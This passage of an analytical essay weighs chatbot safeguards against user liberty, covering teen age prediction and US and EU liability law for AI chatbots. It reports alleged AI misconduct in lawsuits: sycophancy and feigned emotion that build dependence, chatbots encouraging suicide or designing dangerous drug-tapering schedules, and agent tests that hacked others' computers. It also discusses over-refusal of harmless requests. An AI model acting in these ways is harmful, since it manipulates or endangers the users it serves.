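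If the harm is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the provider should act, because 2.4C is more than 0.92C. If it is only 20 times as bad, the first figure falls to 0.48C and the provider should leave the user alone. The two figures are equal when the harm is about 38 times as bad. A provider can be right to act on flags that are usually wrong, but only if the harm is severe or the response does very little harm to a wrongly flagged user.

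The rule can also compare responses. Suppose that reading an unnecessary helpline message costs a user 1 unit, that restricting their account for a day costs 20, and that the harm is 500. Of 1,000 flags, 80 are right and 920 are wrong:

| Response | Share of harm prevented | Harm prevented | Cost of false alarms | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show a helpline message | 10% | 4,000 | 920 | 3,080 |
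| Restrict the account for a day | 30% | 12,000 | 18,400 | −6,400 |

The restriction prevents three times as much harm as the message but does more harm than good overall. If the harm were 2,000 units instead, the net benefit would be 15,080 units for the message and 29,600 for the restriction. In that case, the provider should choose the restriction.

**What the rule leaves out**

The rule assumes that a response does no harm to correctly flagged users. If it harms them by C as well, the break-even point rises only from 38 to about 42, because so few flags are correct. But some responses, such as a police visit, can hurt a person in crisis far more than someone who is fine.

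Averages also don't show which users get the false alarms. A crime novelist or an emergency nurse may trigger the same filter every week. Ten false alarms for one person can be much worse than one each for ten people, particularly if that person starts to feel watched.

Some flagged users will learn which words to avoid or move to a model without safeguards. This lowers e, which providers rarely know. The rule also doesn't help people in danger whom the classifier misses.

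Mill and Feinberg would object to flagging danger alone. An experienced climber who asks about crossing a glacier alone may be in more danger than most people in distress, but if she knows the risk and accepts it, a soft paternalist would give her the information. For a soft paternalist, p has to be the chance that the user is in danger and also either doesn't know the risk or hasn't accepted it, which is harder to detect than danger alone.

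### Degrees of intervention

Providers have many options between full compliance and refusal. From least to most intrusive, they can respond in these ways:

| Response | Example | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | State how often the model gets this kind of question wrong | Everything, at once |
| Add friction | Suggest sleeping on an angry message before sending it | Everything, after a pause |
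| Change a default | Start with a less affectionate tone | Everything, after changing a setting |
| Require opt-in | Offer romantic roleplay only to adults who ask for it and confirm their age | Everything, if they meet the condition |
| Refuse | Decline to write a plan for extreme fasting | Ask for something else, or ask elsewhere |
| Withdraw | Retire the model | Use another product |

Defaults can strongly influence what people choose while leaving every option open. When employers enrol staff in a pension plan automatically and let them leave, more people save. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument that some default is unavoidable, because any way of presenting choices makes some of them more likely. A chatbot must have some tone before the user picks one, so a provider may as well start with one that does not encourage dependence.

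An obstacle that is small for some people can stop others. Mill opposed taxing alcohol solely to discourage drinking, because a higher price is a ban for those who cannot afford it. Similarly, a selfie check is trivial for some adults but shuts out those who have no camera or don't want to give a company a picture of their face.

Secrecy can also change the ranking. An open refusal may be better than switching users to another model without telling them, as ChatGPT's safety routing did in its early days, because users can't object to a change they don't know about.

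When an assumption behind honouring a preference fails, the best response is usually the mildest one that fixes the problem. A user who lacks a fact needs to be told it, while one who is too agitated to think may need a delay. If the product is encouraging dependence, the provider should change the product before restricting the user. Refusal makes most sense when someone else would be harmed, or when the harm is severe and a milder response would probably fail.

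Refusals and withdrawals also affect people for whom every premise holds. Philosophers call a rule impure paternalism when it also restricts people it does not protect. Most chatbot safeguards fit this description because the provider seldom knows who needs them.

### Minors and age prediction

Mill limits his principle to people "of full age". Few people would argue that a 13-year-old should decide alone what a chatbot may discuss, but in practice it is hard to know which users are 13.

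In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (September 2025), Altman wrote that OpenAI puts teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom but wants to "treat our adult users like adults". He wrote that adults who ask for flirtatious conversation, or for help with a story that depicts a suicide, should get it, but teenagers should not.

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced in January that software would estimate which ChatGPT users were under 18. The company's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* describes a separate experience for ages 13 to 17, launched on August 18, that limits content such as graphic violence, romantic roleplay and advice on extreme dieting. In Ortutay's report, OpenAI's Ann O'Leary says the company wants to "treat teens like teens", without talking down to them.

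A single set of rules for ages 13 to 17 is bound to fit some teenagers badly. A 17-year-old who wants to write a serious story about a friend's suicide can't get help she could use well until she turns 18. Rules that loosened with age would fit better, but the software would then have to tell a 15-year-old from a 17-year-old.

According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the age-prediction software uses signals such as general topics of conversation, the times of day someone uses ChatGPT and the age of the account. It can move an account into the teen experience even if the owner has given an adult date of birth. The owner then gets an email and can reverse the change by sending a live selfie or government ID to an outside company, Persona. Persona deletes the images within seven days and does not pass them to OpenAI.

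OpenAI treats users as under 18 when it is unsure of their age. This is reasonable if adults can easily reverse a mistake, since asking an adult for an unnecessary selfie is usually less harmful than showing a child explicit material. But TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that the extra click bothered many wrongly flagged adults less than having their age misjudged and having to hand over more personal information. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, called ID checks a "privacy compromise for adults" but considered them worthwhile.

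Whether these burdens are justified depends on how well the teen protections work. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated on October 7, 2026, rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for under-18s after tests with more than 4,000 prompts. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, but it failed to refer teenagers to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases where testers thought it should have. More than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent produced no alerts, even when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old and talked about harming herself for 15 minutes without setting off an alert.

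The institute also registered test accounts as adults, and the software never moved them to the teen experience, even when the testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. A plain statement of age in a chat was therefore not enough in these tests. Test accounts may lack some of the signals that the software uses, so the result does not show how often the software misses real teenagers.

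Under the rule above, weak protections mean a low e, so asking adults for selfies adds little safety for children. The institute wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it is safe for them. That would protect those who stayed away, but others would register as adults and lose the teen protections that do work. Fixing the alerts and crisis referrals first seems better, with a ban to follow if OpenAI fails to do so.

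### The adult mode that has not arrived

In October 2025, Altman announced that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT from December. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the feature twice and put it on hold indefinitely in March 2026. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date.

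Mill's argument supports such a mode for adults who want it and understand the risks. But nobody, including OpenAI, understands the risks well. *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the company told the Financial Times it would study the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. Advisers had warned that users could form unhealthy attachments. This uncertainty is a good reason to start with a small, carefully monitored trial, but it does not justify a permanent refusal, since adults may reasonably accept unknown risks.

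The risk to children is a stronger reason for delay, and Mill would accept it because the harm would fall on people other than the adults asking for the feature. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's age prediction was wrong about 10% of the time in internal tests. If 100 of every 1,000 users were minors and the software misclassified 10% of both minors and adults, it would let 10 minors into the adult mode and keep 90 adults out. At the same rates, a service with 100 million users would let in a million minors.

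Requiring proof of age from everyone who opts in would greatly reduce this number. Adults who value their privacy could decline and lose only the erotic content, whereas an adult wrongly placed in the teen experience has to prove their age to get back what they already had. A strict check is therefore easier to justify for an optional adult feature than for ordinary use.

### Can a company with a commercial stake judge?

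Even a good rule can give bad results if the person applying it profits from one answer. Mill saw this problem with gambling houses and sellers of alcohol. He called sellers' interest in excessive drinking "a real evil" that justifies restrictions and guarantees that would otherwise violate liberty, but he did not think it justified banning alcohol, because people also drink in moderation.

A chatbot provider that earns more when people keep talking has a reason to call dependence a free choice. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argues that the teen version proves OpenAI can switch off harmful features and chooses to leave them on for adults. This argument goes too far for violent fiction or flirtation, which many adults want and can handle, but it is much more persuasive about emotional dependence. OpenAI's standard for teenagers is that ChatGPT should not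 encourage such dependence or imply it has feelings. Few adults, on reflection, would want a chatbot to mislead them about its feelings to keep them talking, unless they had asked it to play a character.

Commercial pressure can also make a provider too strict. A company that fears lawsuits or bad headlines may refuse harmless requests, because it bears little of the harm this does to the people it turns away. By the time OpenAI shelved the adult mode, some investors had questioned risking its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", according to The Next Web. They may have been right about the business, but they didn't account for what adults would lose or what harm children would be spared.

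Providers cannot avoid these decisions, since shipping a model without safeguards is also a decision. But they need not set every value in the rule themselves. A provider has the data to estimate p, while H and C depend on how people value safety, privacy and being left alone. An outside panel that included clinicians, people who have been through a crisis and people wrongly flagged by a filter could set H and C before the provider knew which choice would make more money. The provider could then publish its false-alarm rate and let users appeal.

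Users can also settle some of these conflicts in advance. Someone with bipolar disorder could tell a chatbot, while well, not to help with large purchases after midnight and to contact their sister if the requests continue. Following that instruction later would respect their considered choice. Mill argued that people cannot use their freedom to sign all of it away, so the instruction should expire or allow cancellation after a delay. The arrangement would not help someone in a first manic episode, who would have had no reason to set it up.

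## What the law requires of a provider that knows of a risk

When a provider misjudges a risk, a court may later decide what the provider should have done. In the United States, most legal claims about chatbots rest on long-standing rules about negligence, product liability and misleading marketing. These rules differ in how much a claimant must prove about what the provider knew.

### Four kinds of claim

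| Claim | What the provider did wrong | What it must have known |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Took less care than a reasonable company would, and so caused harm | The risk, or enough that a reasonable company would have discovered it |
| Failure to warn | Sold a product with a hidden danger and no adequate warning | In most states, a danger that was known or that science could have revealed at the time |
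| Defective design | Sold a product less safe than consumers expect, or with risks that outweigh its benefits | Often nothing, though many courts count only foreseeable risks |
| Deceptive trade practice | Said or left out something likely to mislead a reasonable consumer | Often nothing for an order to stop, but more for penalties |

Failure to warn and defective design often come under strict liability, which means the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. Internal records still help the claimant. If engineers proposed a safer version and managers rejected it, their emails show both that the company foresaw the risk and that a better design was possible. Proof that a company knew of a danger and ignored it can also lead a court to add punitive damages.

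### How much care is enough

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner was careless to leave the barge without an attendant in New York harbour. He reasoned that the answer depends on three things: the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Suppose a chatbot discusses coming off prescription medicines in 2 million conversations a year, and the provider finds in testing that it suggests a dangerous schedule in 1 of every 1,000. That makes 2,000 dangerous replies a year. If 1 in 200 of them leads to a serious injury, and the average loss per injury is $1 million, the yearly harm is 10 injuries, or $10 million.

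A filter that sends these users to a pharmacist would prevent $6 million of harm, 60% of the total. It would cost $2.5 million, including the inconvenience to people who would have got a good answer. Because that is less than the harm prevented, leaving the filter out is negligent under the formula. Refusing to discuss medicines at all would prevent the other $4 million of harm, but the formula would not require it if it deprived users of help worth $30 million.

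Whether the provider needs the filter depends on the test result. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the filter would prevent only $600,000 of harm, and the provider could reasonably do without it. A provider that never ran the test can't simply plead ignorance, because the test is itself an often cheap precaution.

Juries rarely do such calculations, and the figures in a real case are much less certain, but the situation is realistic. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a lawsuit by the parents of a woman who died. They allege that, before her death, ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive.

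### What users can sign away

A provider's terms of service give it only limited protection. People accept a risk, in the legal sense, only if they know what it is, and someone who reads that ChatGPT can make mistakes does not learn that it might encourage a delusion. Minors can usually cancel their contracts. Many courts refuse to enforce waivers that cover gross negligence or injuries from defective products. A third party, such as a relative whom a deluded user attacks, never agreed to the terms.

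Florida goes further and argues that OpenAI's dealings with users are unconscionable, meaning too unfair for the law to allow. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) objects that OpenAI offers take-it-or-leave-it terms and gives consumers no reasonable opportunity to understand how ChatGPT works. This argument comes close to treating OpenAI knowing more than its users as a legal wrong in itself.

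Florida must also show that the contract terms unreasonably favour OpenAI, according to the complaint's description of the law. But Florida doesn't identify any clause that does so. It repeats its allegations that OpenAI misleads people about safety and lacks adequate safeguards, which fit its other claims better. The argument that OpenAI's terms are take-it-or-leave-it is unlikely to succeed alone, because nearly all consumer software comes on such terms.

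### The Character.AI ruling

The mother of Sewell Setzer III, the 14-year-old Character.AI user, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a valid claim.

*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a critical post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, explains that the judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as missing age checks, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She found that the companies had created a foreseeable risk by releasing it. For the failure-to-warn claim, it was enough that the mother said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers.

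The finding about Google matters most for what providers put in writing. In 2021, before the app's developers left, Google decided not to launch their chatbot. Employees worried that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to its text. The judge held that these allegations could support an inference that Google had "actual knowledge" of a defective product. The post objects that she could not yet consider anything Google or Character had done since to fix the problem. The objection is fair, and such evidence could have changed the result later in the case.

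The post also calls the line between an app's defects and its expression "illusory". The line seems clear enough for age checks, since an app can check ages regardless of what its characters say. It is much harder to draw for sycophancy, because a flattering tone is both a design choice and a form of expression.

The parties settled in January 2026. No jury heard the evidence and no appeals court reviewed the order, so the order is a weak precedent, though still useful to plaintiffs.

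### What Florida alleges

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026, in a state court in Highlands County. Four of the ten counts rest on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. The other six are for negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida wants damages, court orders and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Under the trade practices law, a violation is wilful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

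The most specific allegations about knowledge concern the launch of GPT-4o in 2024. According to the complaint, OpenAI moved the launch up to the day before Google planned to release a rival model, which left one week for safety testing that should have taken months. Altman allegedly overruled staff who asked for more time. The catastrophic-risk team later admitted that the process had been "squeezed". Florida also alleges that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on how to control advanced AI, but gave it 1–2%.

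In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the press release about the suit, Florida accuses OpenAI of "suppressing internal safety warnings". But the complaint mostly describes warnings that managers heard and ignored or overruled. Ignoring a warning is evidence of negligence, while suppressing one would be better evidence of deception because it would mean OpenAI hid what it knew.

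Some of the evidence is also too general. The complaint quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but fear of a future superintelligence doesn't show that he knew a chatbot might help a teenager plan a suicide. Florida's privacy claim has a similar gap. It relies on a federal children's privacy law that applies to a general service only if the operator has actual knowledge that it is collecting data from a child under 13, and Florida infers that knowledge largely from widespread news reports.

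The failure-to-warn count covers some dangers that are much better established than others. Florida says that OpenAI never warned users that ChatGPT might volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence, or that it could cause cognitive decline and addiction in teenagers. Chat logs can prove that ChatGPT volunteered such suggestions. The complaint's evidence for cognitive decline and addiction includes the OpenAI and MIT trial in which heavier users were lonelier, but that finding cannot establish whether heavier use caused the loneliness. A company has no duty to warn of a danger that nobody could have known about at the time.

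### The suits by other states

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states have the same lawyers and that long passages in their complaints are identical. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents. They also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent, and they describe sycophancy and imitated emotion as ways of making users dependent.

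The states argue that these harms were foreseeable and that OpenAI misled people into thinking it tested ChatGPT adequately, according to *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (Associated Press, 2026). All the incidents may predate August, when OpenAI launched its version of ChatGPT for teenagers. That could limit what the courts order OpenAI to change, though it wouldn't excuse earlier conduct.

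OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It also said that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skills or productivity (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). These figures are evidence against the charge that ChatGPT addicts teenagers in general, but they reveal little about the few who may be in serious trouble, because an average hides them.

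Texas brought a similar suit against OpenAI and Altman the same month. Such cases can end in large settlements. In August, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram. The agreement ended a trial over social media addiction and settled claims by nearly every state.

### The private suits

Most private suits against OpenAI in California's state courts are now before one judge. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court coordinated twelve of them in February. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) includes the plaintiffs' summary of eight cases, which lists the deaths of five people aged 16 to 48. Four of the eight include a claim of negligence per se, which treats breaking a safety law as carelessness.

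Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation that helped bring the Character.AI case, filed more suits on October 14. One concerns Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. Tech Justice Law (2026) says ChatGPT brought up philosophy without being asked and persuaded him that to live was to suffer and that dying would set him free. It also says police found no family or emotional cause. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works say months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic. The claims in these three suits include product liability, negligence, invasion of privacy and deliberately encouraging suicide. Tech Justice Law expects the suits to join the coordinated cases.

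A federal court is hearing a case about Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. OpenAI wanted the case to wait for a state case about the same events, but Judge Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The federal case is about Soelberg's own death, so his consent to OpenAI's terms could matter there. It could hardly matter in the state case, which is mainly about his mother's death.

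### Causation, speech and misuse

OpenAI's main defense in the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old ChatGPT user, is that the chatbot did not cause his death. The company says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Earlier illness does not defeat a claim if the chatbot made a death more likely and the death would not otherwise have happened, and 100 good replies do not excuse a later one that helped with a suicide method. But both points make it harder to show what would have happened without ChatGPT.

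Population statistics alone will rarely prove that a chatbot caused a particular death. In a civil case, the claimant must show a more than 50% chance that the product caused the harm. Suppose that, among similar people, 4 in 10,000 die by suicide in a year without a chatbot and 6 in 10,000 die with one. The chatbot then causes a third of the deaths among its users, but no family could prove from these figures that it caused their relative's death. The figures would be enough only if the chatbot more than doubled the risk. Families therefore depend heavily on chat logs, which can show what a person read shortly before they died.

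The second defence is free speech. In 1991 a US appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who needed liver transplants after trusting a guide to wild mushrooms. The court said that the ideas in a book are not a product, but it distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which pilots use much like a compass. A chatbot's schedule for reducing a drug dose is a lot like a chart, while the philosophical conversations in the Habib case look more like a book, so the free speech defence may be harder to overcome in that suit.

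In the Character.AI case, the judge was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech organisation FIRE, criticises her analysis as cursory and notes that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. Her doubt that the chatbot's words are speech is hard to defend. But free speech has never protected everything a company does with words, and it does not protect misleading advertising, for example.

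OpenAI has also argued that Raine misused ChatGPT, partly because its terms require users under 18 to have a parent's consent. Misuse is a good defence when the company could not have expected it, but a much weaker one when the user relied on a familiar trick, such as presenting a real plan as fiction, because providers test for these before release. OpenAI makes a related argument in a suit over the Florida State University shooting, saying that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

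### How lawsuits bring records into the open

During the discovery stage of a US lawsuit, each side can demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath. This can reveal material that users never see, such as test results, internal warnings and the reasons for a launch date. State investigators can demand records before they sue. Miller (2026) reports in *US state AGs' probe into ChatGPT adds to growing legal pressure* that in June state attorneys general were seeking internal OpenAI documents about consumer data and the safety of minors.

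Testimony from one lawsuit can also be used in another. In Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI over its change to a for-profit company, a jury heard a former board member's testimony about a "toxic culture of lying". Florida's consumer safety complaint quotes that testimony, as well as a deposition by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist.

On December 3, a court ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge chats over OpenAI's objections, which cited the police investigation and Canadian privacy law. The Canadian Press reports that neither the police nor British Columbia had asked for the chats to stay sealed. OpenAI also failed to show that a US law against disclosing users' electronic communications applies to ChatGPT. If other courts agree, litigants will find it easier to obtain chats, including those of people who assumed nobody would read them.

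Discovery is a limited source of public knowledge. Courts often let companies mark internal documents as confidential, and a settlement can end a case before those documents come out at trial. Lawsuits also start with people who were harmed and found a lawyer, so even thousands of pages of records may not show how common the harm is.

### Whether liability discourages testing

If a test result can become evidence, a company may prefer not to run the test. Opponents have already used OpenAI's public disclosures against it. Florida quotes a 2023 OpenAI report, which warned that GPT-4 might give "advice on committing crimes", to show that the company knew of the danger. It also quotes OpenAI's admission that an update had made GPT-4o too supportive.

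A rule based on what a company should have known weakens the incentive to avoid testing. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a chatbot has a serious fault. Testing costs $0.5 million and a repair costs $5 million, so testing and repairing any fault costs 0.5 + 0.30 × 5 = $2 million on average. If the provider doesn't test and the fault harms people, a court may decide that it should have tested and award $20 million. If q is the chance that a fault leads to this award, not testing costs 0.30 × 20 × q = $6 million × q on average, which is less than $2 million only if q is below one in three. Outsiders can raise q by agreeing on which tests every provider should run.

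The law protects repairs better than it protects candid writing. US evidence rules generally stop plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove negligence or a defect, so that companies are not afraid to fix things. That protection doesn't cover a memo that proposed the repair before anyone was hurt. An employee who puts even a vague worry in an email, as the Google employees did in 2021, creates evidence of knowledge that mentioning it over lunch would not.

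Under a compromise in US law since 2005, hospitals can send reports about safety problems to specialist organisations, and courts generally can't use those reports in malpractice suits, but patients can still obtain their own medical records. A similar rule for AI could protect a provider's analysis of a failure but not the chat logs or test scores. It would need narrow limits, or companies would classify every embarrassing document as protected analysis.

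Tests can also cause harm. Iowa's suit has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, and the Iowa Attorney General (2026) led 14 other states in demanding that OpenAI stop the tests that had resulted in hacking until it showed it could run them in a controlled way. Holding a company responsible for a test that breaks into someone else's computers is sensible and gives it a reason to test safely, but punishing it for what a safe test reveals would discourage testing.

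### Laws written for chatbots

California's SB 243 sets duties for operators of companion chatbots, which it defines as systems capable of meeting a person's social needs over repeated conversations. It excludes some bots, such as those used only for customer service, but the definition looks broad enough to include ChatGPT. An operator must tell people that they are talking to a machine, have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, publish that procedure on its website, and refer users at risk to crisis services. For users it knows are minors, it must also take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images.

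Someone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more. The law creates the operator's duty, so they do not have to persuade a court that one existed. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. This number is of limited use, because a high count could mean either many people in distress or an oversensitive filter, and the law does not require operators to count the people a filter missed.

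The duties to minors depend on what the operator knows, which could reward a company for not finding out a user's age. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, avoids this by requiring safeguards for suicidal users of any age. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) mentions a Senate bill with a simpler rule, which would ban AI companions for minors.

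### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and explicitly counts software as a product. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the maker was careless. Damage includes medically recognised harm to mental health. A company cannot use its terms of service to exclude this liability.

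The directive deals with hidden information more directly than American law does:

1. The claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets.
3. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

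Under the third step, a court may assume the worst about a company that stays silent, which applies the logic of Grossman's blank label to product defects. The company can try to rebut this presumption, but it will usually need its own records to do so.

A company can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence in some cases. Because the defence depends on what anyone could have known, a provider cannot qualify for it by skipping an available test that would have revealed the defect.

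It is still unclear whether bad advice counts as a defect. The directive's introduction says that information is not a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's top court ruled on a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a skin reaction, but the court held that the error did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot provider will surely cite that case. The injured user can reply that the chatbot software produced the advice itself rather than printing a columnist's, as the newspaper did.

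### Negligence or strict liability

Legal scholars disagree about whether AI companies should pay only when they were careless (negligence) or for all the harm their products cause (strict liability). The economist Steven Shavell set out the basic trade-off in 1980. In the medicines example, a provider that adds the filter has taken reasonable care, so under negligence the remaining $4 million of harm falls on users. Under strict liability the provider pays for that harm, which gives it a reason to look for better safeguards and to consider whether to offer the service so widely.

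Gabriel Weil has argued for strict liability for some of the harm that advanced AI systems cause, partly because courts will struggle to define reasonable care for a technology that even its makers poorly understand. Bryan Choi prefers negligence because it focuses on the people who build and manage AI systems and on what they did. A negligence trial can also produce standards of good practice that other companies follow.

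Strict liability has a further advantage where the provider knows more than everyone else. If the provider pays whether or not it knew of the danger, it gains much less from avoiding a test or keeping a worry out of its emails. But the provider pays for the harm without collecting the full value of the help it gives, especially to people who use a chatbot for free, so it might stop answering medical questions even if the answers do much more good than harm. Full compensation also gives users less reason to be careful.

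Strict liability suits harms with a clear cause and a recognisable error, such as a wrong dose. It is a poor fit for emotional dependence, because a court would first have to decide how much of a person's loneliness came from the chatbot, and researchers cannot yet determine that. A court can, however, decide whether the provider tested for dependence and acted on the results.
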